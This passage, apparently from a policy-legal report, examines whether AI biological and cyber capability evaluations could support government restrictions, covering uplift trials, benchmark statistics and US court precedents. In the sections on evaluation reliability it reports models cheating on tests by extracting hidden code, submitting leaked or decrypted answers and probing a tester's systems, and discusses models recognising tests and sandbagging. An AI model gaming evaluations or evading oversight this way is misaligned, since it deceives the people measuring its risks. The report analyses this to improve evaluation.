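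*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests AI models, argues that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn to handle small volumes of liquid and keep samples sterile in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to run a full procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. If they're right, a government should care less about whether a model can replace an expert's judgement and more about whether it can get a patient beginner through a documented procedure.

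### Expert question sets

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and the model must select all the true ones and no others. Experts score only about 22%, even though they may use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

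The strict scoring explains part of that low figure. An expert who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get all five right only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A model that is right on 90% of statements would score about 59%. A moderate advantage on each statement therefore looks like a much larger advantage on the test. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, another page of the outside notes on its system card.

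In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, so a similar result from a new model adds little information. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outperformed every earlier one on three of four knowledge tests. Question sets were most useful when models did badly on them, because a model that scores below experts probably can't replace one. A high score shows that the model contains the knowledge, but not that a beginner could ask for it, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the steps in a correct one.

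### Planning trials

In a planning trial, people try to write a workable plan for a biological project, some with a model and some without, and specialists grade the plans. Trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4, without significance tests. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

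An official who relies on a ratio also needs the underlying scores, because a ratio of 2.5 could mean that average scores rose from 4% to 10% or from 30% to 75%. Even a plan with a high score may fail, since one critical error can be enough to ruin an experiment. In a later virology trial, people who used Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6.

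Early studies by OpenAI and the think tank RAND found no significant uplift in 2024, using models that are now far out of date.

### The Active Site trial

Laboratory trials come closest to measuring what people can actually do. In a small early trial, Anthropic tested eight people and found no evidence of uplift. Another early trial, with ten employees of Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, suggested that the model helped, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

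The nonprofit Active Site then ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off.

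Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and four hours of training in using AI, but no training in the laboratory techniques. Each task came with a goal but no procedure, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

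The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

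| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The p-value is how often luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, the models made no significant difference to the main result. The gain among regular attenders is significant, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from one of several comparisons and leaves out the people who dropped out.

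The other results mostly favour the models. People who had them succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, grew their cells about six days sooner, and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

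Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. The DNA task was also simpler than real work of this kind. The trial therefore can't show how many participants could have set up a laboratory and completed such a project alone.

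### How large a trial would have to be

Success rates were far lower than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents forecast 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. When so few people succeed, a trial needs many more participants to detect a difference.

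Suppose 5% of unaided beginners succeed and a model doubles this to 10%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call the trial's power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90))² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The average of the two success rates is 0.075, and the square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving the difference would require roughly four times as many participants.

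By the same formula, a trial with 77 people in each group would detect this doubling only about 22% of the time. The expected difference is about eight successes instead of four, which can easily be lost in chance variation. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their figures are higher partly because they tested only for improvement, which requires fewer people than testing for a difference in either direction.

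The null result therefore does not show that the models were useless. The ratio between the groups' success rates on the core tasks could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled a beginner's chances. But 73 of the 77 people given leading models without safety filters failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, and a developer could fairly cite this against a claim that mid-2025 models had turned ordinary people into competent virologists.

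Statistical significance is also a stricter test than the law's preponderance standard. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis found about a 78% probability that the models improved success on the core tasks. A court could accept that the models probably helped and still find that the government had not shown they helped enough to matter.

### Did the models fail or did the beginners?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses a reanalysis of the DNA task by SecureBio and RAND to challenge the obvious reading of the trial, that beginners knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. Under the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right pieces of DNA but only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on work look like a severe obstacle.

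But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. People who chose correctly may have been more capable in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for everyone else.

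The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems reasonable, because a better model can stop recommending the wrong materials, even if it can't do much about a user's poor manual skills.

Newer evidence on the other side comes from *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tested how well models design complete experiments that assemble and copy DNA. Current models could handle many of the individual steps but did not reliably combine them into a working plan. A failed plan typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the subject would see the mistake, so beginners are the least likely to notice it.

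### Large gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on tasks that people can do at a computer. The study compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. It recruited 57 beginners and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models were about as old as those in Active Site's study. Beginners with models did better on seven of eight sets of tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%.

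Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with a model divided by the odds without one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. That is still a large gain, but an official who told a court that accuracy had quadrupled would be wrong.

Both results can be true, partly because the tasks differ. A person can copy a model's correct answer into a form without understanding it, but growing cells takes practice. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners who used them, so the beginners were missing some of the models' benefit even before any lab work.

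Time probably matters too. Active Site's internet group had up to 156 hours in the laboratory to find information that a model could have provided in a minute. Zhang and colleagues' one exception, a long virology design task, is consistent with this. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so the model group no longer had much of an advantage in finding information. The task also had some problems, including a missing section of the instructions.

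*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from such different kinds of study. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results for each kind of user. A computer-based study is therefore good evidence that a model helps people plan, but weak evidence that it helps them produce anything.

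Automation may narrow this gap. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA pieces and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every model did better than the median expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory experiments, a robot assembled DNA using code written by an OpenAI model. Using such a robot takes less manual skill, but someone still has to buy it, keep it supplied and notice when something goes wrong.

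### The latest models and the shift to experts

The newest evidence is mostly about experts, because developers have largely stopped disputing whether models can help beginners. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to make a novel weapon. According to MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several models as having reached CB-1, so its tests now concentrate on CB-2.

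Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty".

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams of scientists use the model on research problems for 16 hours. One problem concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 people on the bacteriophage problem said they could not have done it in the time without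 the model. Both results rest on people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, which a control group would measure directly.

The model seems to save experts a lot of time on reading and analysis, but its judgement remains poor. According to the card, it overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have crossed the threshold. A company can perhaps accept that vagueness, but a government that restricted a model on the same basis would be holding its developer to an unwritten standard.

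Government testers have published less about biology than about hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is consistent with the results from the question sets. No government has published a laboratory trial of a 2026 model as large as Active Site's.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

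Developers have mostly acted without proof. When Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Opus 4, it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but it had not established that the model had done so. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm.

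This change came about because models overtook experts on the question sets. While models did worse than experts, a developer could use these tests to show cheaply that the danger was low. Developers then lost that evidence and had no quick replacement for it. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to an account by someone who helped run it, published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026). Four leading models came out during the trial. A developer with a few weeks before a release can't wait for such a trial.

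The same account advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are urgent, because filters take months to develop. Building them early also lets a developer correct its mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were catching too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on fields such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

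A government could borrow part of this reasoning. In *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, the court allowed a regulator to act on suggestive evidence when the possible harm was serious, and a pandemic would be far worse than lead poisoning. *Pfizer* likewise gave weight to irreversible harm. A regulator could show more than a hypothetical risk by pointing to expert-level test scores, better plans and a plausible route from those plans to a weapon.

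Being unable to rule out biological uplift is a poor reason, on its own, to restrict access to a model. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the benzene case. The reason also applies equally to every leading model, so it can't explain why a government restricted only one of them. It may also apply indefinitely, since no trial can prove that a model will help nobody.

Developers also used this reasoning to justify fairly mild measures. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards that hardly affected lawyers and programmers, and kept selling their models. A government could use the same reasoning to require testing or filters on a narrow set of biological requests, but it would need much better evidence to withdraw the whole model.

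METR's account suggests an important exception. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. There is therefore a considerably stronger case for delaying an open release on incomplete evidence than for recalling a hosted model on the same evidence.

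### How far the evidence supports each link

The strength of the evidence for a dangerous capability depends on the specific claim. The claim that leading models know practical virology better than most virologists would probably meet a clear-and-convincing standard, and the claim that they help beginners plan would at least meet a preponderance standard. The published trials do not show that models substantially raise a beginner's chance of producing a virus. Newer models may well do so, but no published trial as large as Active Site's has tested them. There is fairly good evidence that models speed up experts' research, but even Anthropic's own tests do not show that models can replace the specialists needed for a novel weapon.

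Biological trials provide little evidence about whether attackers can get past current safeguards. Active Site switched the filters off for its trial. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but that finding dates from 2025 and is based on participants' comments rather than a test of which requests the filters would block. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic now puts strong biology filters on Fable and gives the less restricted Mythos only to organisations that apply for access.

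Evidence also comes from real use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. The cases fit the view that people with training are the greater concern. They show that such people try to use public models for such research, but not that a model gave any of them a weapon.

Biological trials have one advantage over most cyber tests in measuring marginal risk, because they usually compare people using the model with people using only the internet. In Active Site's trial, five people in the internet group completed the core tasks without any AI. But an attacker in late 2026 can also choose another model, and a comparison with the internet can't measure how much one model adds to what the others already provide. To measure that, a government would need a trial that compares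 people using the model in question with people using the best model that anyone can download.

Like the cyber tests, these studies don't measure whether a restriction would work. An attacker also has to obtain materials, including DNA from suppliers who may check the order. Stricter checks might stop more people than restricting one model would, because they apply whichever model an attacker used. Withdrawing a model entirely would also take it away from people who develop vaccines and treatments, and no uplift trial has measured how much that would harm their work.

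## Can an evaluation result carry legal weight?

An evaluation result can carry legal weight, but usually for a narrower claim than the one an official wants to make. For example, testers can often prove that a model wrote a working exploit under stated conditions, but can rarely prove from the same test that the model is too dangerous to sell.

Even the narrow claim may depend on how the testers score the model's runs. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how many hours a human would need, that a model completes half the time (METR 2026). The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any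 of these figures reliable, but an official who wanted to restrict the model, or a developer who wanted to defend it, could have quoted whichever figure helped their case.

### How a test can miss a capability

A low score may only mean that the testers gave the model too small a computing budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models with far larger budgets than most published tests allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of software repair tasks, nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 points. In AISI's capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

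Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A legal threshold that fixed a small budget would therefore tend to understate the capabilities of the newest models most, and those are the ones governments want to restrict. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. This would also help a court, because high-budget scores are a guide to what a foreign intelligence service could do, and low-budget scores to what an ordinary criminal could do.

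In the cyber tests, the models learned after each submission whether they had succeeded. That seems realistic, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit works. It would be less realistic in biology, where a beginner may need weeks to find out that a procedure has failed.

Outside testers can also wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because some companies' servers silently block dangerous requests. *FUSE* (2026) tested twelve models for dangerous chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and found that its measure of silent filtering ranged from 0 to 78.6%.

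### What ten failures prove

Suppose testers ask a model ten times to write an exploit and it fails every time. They might conclude that it can't do it. But if the model's true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the testers can't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would still fail every attempt in about one of every twenty ten-attempt tests. An attacker using it would need about four attempts on average to succeed.

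| Attempts, all failed | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times, so a model that failed all five runs of a task might still succeed at it almost half the time. The average over 71 exercises is much more precise than the result for any one of them, but an order restricting access may depend on a single dangerous task. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that attackers would do no better than the testers. A better prompt or tool could raise the true success rate above 26%.

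One success is much stronger evidence about what a model can do than ten failures. A model that writes a working exploit once in ten attempts has shown that it can. Its success rate could still be as low as 0.5%, but an attacker who can easily check the results can keep trying, and at that rate a thousand independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues are a little more cautious, and treat a task as within a model's ability only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs.

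Poor prompts, a small budget or a broken tool can cause an evaluation to understate a model's capabilities, but not to overstate them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also fail because it has recognised the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model did best.

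A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The best evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), models misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when the researchers added such reasoning. These experiments concerned honesty, not hacking skill, so they are only indirect evidence that models hide dangerous abilities (sandbagging).

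Testers can't be sure from what a model writes whether it knows it is being tested. A developer's own *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

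For a court, a model's awareness that it is being tested is mainly a reason to doubt reassuring results, because the model can hide what it is able to do. It can't display an ability that it lacks, though it can pass a test without the ability that the testers wanted to measure.

### How a test can overstate a capability

In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating. One of the tests, Cybench, reuses challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors have posted many of the solutions online. GPT-5 found and submitted leaked answers in three cases, and OpenAI's earlier o3 did so in one. In another test, CVE-Bench, a model has to affect a server by exploiting a particular known flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded one server with random data until it stopped responding, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success. Overloading a server is a real but crude attack, and it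 doesn't test whether a model can write exploits.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a more extreme case. AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Asking models about their conduct didn't help much, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but says its methods may become less effective as models improve.

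Even elaborate cheating may barely change a model's score. The Decoder describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, found the encrypted answers online and wrote a program to decrypt all 1,266 of them. Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in one set of BrowseComp results and reran those questions with the leaks removed. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. By contrast, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated. A developer who finds cheating in a government's test can therefore fairly ask for the score without it, but the cheating alone doesn't refute the test.

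A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *FUSE* relies partly on multiple-choice questions and acknowledges that these overstate what a model would reveal in its own words, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how test format and the software around a model affect safety scores. It predicts that multiple-choice tests will also misjudge biological and cyber risks, but leaves testing this to later research. Cyber ranges without defenders and laboratory trials with free materials also differ from real attacks. Success in such a test proves that the model can help with part of an attack, but the government needs other evidence about the rest.

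### Testers who depend on someone else

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says this review was about confidentiality and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

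None of this suggests that METR's findings were wrong. A court could still reasonably give more weight to an unfavourable finding made under such an agreement than to a favourable one, because the developer could have blocked some unfavourable conclusions and didn't.

Government testers may be too close to the officials who restrict access. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic. An official who has already decided to act may pressure testers in the same department or just quote the most alarming number they produce. AISI is more independent of American officials, but it depends on developers for access to models before release.

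### The test for expert evidence in court

American trial judges have a test for technical evidence of doubtful quality. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two children with birth defects sued the maker of a drug that their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. They may consider:

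- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to be reliable. Since December 2023, it has stated explicitly that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets this requirement.

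Capability evaluations would do fairly well on some of these points. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a capture-the-flag exercise, and several governments and companies use them. The main weakness of capability evaluations is their error rate, because nobody knows how often a model with an alarming score would have been harmless in practice, or how often a model with a reassuring score goes on to help an attacker.

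In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the opinion and the data. An electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. An expert who predicted attacks on hospitals based only on a test of a model with its safeguards off, on an undefended network, would face much the same objection.

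These rules bind courts but not agencies. In a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency receive almost any evidence that is relevant and not repetitive. *Biestek*, the disability benefits case, shows that a reviewing court may accept an expert's testimony even when the underlying data is undisclosed. Some judges still expect agencies to respect the idea behind *Daubert*. In the asylum case *Niam v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the "spirit" of *Daubert* applies to agencies. A developer could probably invoke the full *Daubert* test only where a trial judge hears new evidence, as may happen in a First Amendment challenge.

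### When a test must resemble the world

Agencies often rely on simplified tests and computer models, and courts allow this if the model bears a rational relationship to reality. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit found the relationship too weak. The EPA had to decide which of 189 air pollutants posed a "high risk", and it used one generic model to estimate people's exposure to all of them. The model treated every pollutant as a gas that left a ten-metre chimney at 20°C.

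One of the pollutants was MDI, which manufacturers use to make foams and coatings. MDI is a solid at 20°C, hardly evaporates and usually spreads as fine particles. When an industry association pointed this out, the EPA replied that MDI probably left factories at higher temperatures, but the agency's own record showed that MDI is still a solid at 37°C.

The court struck down the listing. It didn't demand a perfect fit, because every model simplifies. It even accepted the assumption that MDI came out of a single chimney rather than leaking from all over a factory, since the association had no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in that respect. But the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will examine detailed evidence that the model doesn't fit. The EPA had also dropped its own "reality check", which would have excluded chemicals that no reporting factory emitted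 in large amounts.

A rule that restricted every AI model above a certain benchmark score could be challenged in the same way. The agency might have a good general defence of the benchmark and still lose to a developer who showed that its model had looked up most of the answers.

The EPA also lost on a second ground. The only harm in the study it relied on was nasal irritation in rats, which was far milder than the serious harms, such as cancer, the agency had said it was looking for. A government that restricts a model to prevent catastrophic attacks has a similar problem if its evidence consists of minor software flaws.

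Tests with the safeguards off measure something close to the worst case, and AISI's *Incident Report* calls the conditions of its cyber tests "deliberately permissive". The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Association of Battery Recyclers, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) suggests how a court might treat such a test. In that case, the EPA decided whether industrial waste was toxic by simulating what would leak out if someone dumped it in a household landfill above groundwater, with a drinking-water well 500 feet away.

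The court accepted this test for most waste from mineral processing. The EPA had found 14 cases in which companies had likely or possibly dumped such waste in municipal landfills, including one with an eyewitness. The evidence wasn't conclusive, but it made the scenario plausible. The court rejected the test for waste from old gas plants, an industry that had closed about 40 years earlier. The EPA's main evidence there was a handbook that mentioned municipal landfills as one way to dispose of non-hazardous waste. The handbook showed only that the dumping was possible, and the EPA had not produced "a shred of evidence" that it had happened or was likely to.

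By this reasoning, a test with the safeguards off is a fair basis for restricting a downloadable model, because users do remove them. For a model that runs on its developer's servers, the government would need some evidence that attackers get past the filters or could steal the weights, but it would not have to show that they usually succeed.

Both decisions also relied on *Chevron* to decide whether the statute allowed the agency's approach, a question judges must now answer themselves. The rational-relationship requirement still applies because it comes from ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review.

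An agency can make its statistical model easier to defend by comparing it with alternatives. In a later case on ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the EPA's risk estimate. The court described how the EPA chose its data, built several models and considered which fitted best. AI testers could similarly report whether an AI model stays above the threshold when they change the budget, the prompts or the scoring rule.

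### The lesson of forensic science

Courts have previously accepted technical methods too early. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare features such as fingerprints, bite marks and marks on bullets. Judges had admitted many of these methods for decades, largely because examiners were experienced and confident, although no one had yet properly measured how often they were wrong.

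PCAST argued that experience can't replace studies in which examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know. It found that bite-mark analysis fell far short of scientific validity. It found fingerprint comparison valid, but with a false-positive rate that could be as high as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. The report also cited an FBI study that used DNA to recheck 80 hair matches made under a microscope and found that nine (11%) were wrong.

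The council used the same arithmetic as the ten-attempt example. If examiners make no mistakes in 100 comparisons, their true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and PCAST wanted courts to be told that upper figure. The Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit, and many judges went on accepting the methods, partly because earlier judges had. If a court accepts an AI threshold today for lack of anything better, later courts could go on accepting it for just as long.

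Forensic scientists can measure their errors because they can prepare samples with a known source. AI testers could do the same for part of the claim that a model is dangerous, though not for all of it, since nobody learns what would have happened if a restricted model had stayed available. A developer could train some models to hide a hacking skill, remove the skill from others, and ask a government institute to say which is which. The share the institute got wrong would be its error rate. Most forensic examiners had no measured error rate when courts first accepted their evidence.

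### A worked record

Suppose the institute that tested Heron, an invented model, retests it before the government acts, and this time also tests a rival model and the public version. The institute has five working days. After each run, its staff read the transcripts and remove any success that involved cheating.

| Test | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heron, safeguards off, 100 exploit tasks | 70 solved, 62 without cheating | 52–71% |
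| Best downloadable rival, same tasks and budget | 41 solved without cheating | 32–51% |
| Public version of Heron, safeguards on, 40 requests | 3 working exploits | 2–20% |

Heron leads the rival by 21 percentage points, with a range of about 7 to 35 points. That range and those for the first two rows assume the tasks are a random sample of similar ones. The staff chose the 40 requests after spending a morning finding out which wordings got past the filters. Nobody outside the institute has repeated any of the tests, and the developer hasn't seen them. The government then orders the developer to cut off all foreign users.

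Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the government would have a good case on capability if it relied on the 62 rather than the 70. An order that quoted the higher figure would contradict the agency's own record. Heron also clearly adds some capability beyond the rival's, although the agency should explain why a lead that could be as small as 7 points matters. The three exploits prove that someone can get past the filters, but they don't show how often a typical attacker would, because the staff had picked promising wordings first. An agency that estimated that rate from the three exploits would make a mistake similar to the regulator's in *Gulf South*, the formaldehyde case.

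The order is the weakest part of the case. The agency has not explained in the record why foreign users are the danger or what foreign hospitals would lose, so a court could well find that it ignored an important aspect of the problem. A court would be much more likely to uphold an order that required the developer to repair the filters.

The record would probably satisfy the export control standard of "unacceptable risk", and the first row alone might too. Congress has exempted such decisions from ordinary review, so a court would be unlikely to weigh any of these numbers. But the regulation is about military-intelligence use, and the record contains nothing about any intelligence service, so the government would not meet a standard that required "specific and articulable facts" about one.

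Suppose the EU's AI Office had produced the same record in an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. The three exploits and Heron's lead over the rival would probably amount to a "serious and substantiated concern", if the Office could explain how such exploits would lead to harm on the scale the Act covers. The European Commission could then ask for better filters. A recall would be hard to justify as proportionate, because 37 of the 40 requests failed and the developer might be able to block the other three within days.

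### What would make the record stronger

The institute could improve the record most easily by writing down its method before it sees Heron, including the tasks, the budget, the scoring rules, the treatment of cheating and the score that would count as dangerous. Nobody could then accuse it of choosing requests that it already knew would work. Developers rarely set thresholds this precisely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

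The institute should also run the tests on several rival models, including the public versions of closed models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets, over a wide range. The institute should publish the uncertainty range with every score. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily models recognise each test, so that a court could judge how far to trust a low score.

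Another laboratory should then reproduce the main results using the same version of Heron. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can repeat a test independently only if they keep access to the old version of a model after the developer updates it. More time would also let testers design tests for the particular model. The longest evaluations in Charnock and colleagues' survey of access last over 20 business days. A government that fears an imminent attack can't wait that long, but it could act on the first results and let the second laboratory continue.

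*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for research papers that would also suit official reports. Authors would list every safety claim, its scope, and the evidence a reviewer would need to check it. A claim would get full weight if the evidence is public, and somewhat less if only approved reviewers can see it. If nobody outside can check the evidence, authors could mention the claim as background but not use it to show that a model is above or below a danger threshold. By that standard, a bypass that officials had described only verbally, as Anthropic says happened in June 2026, could prompt a proper test but not justify a recall.

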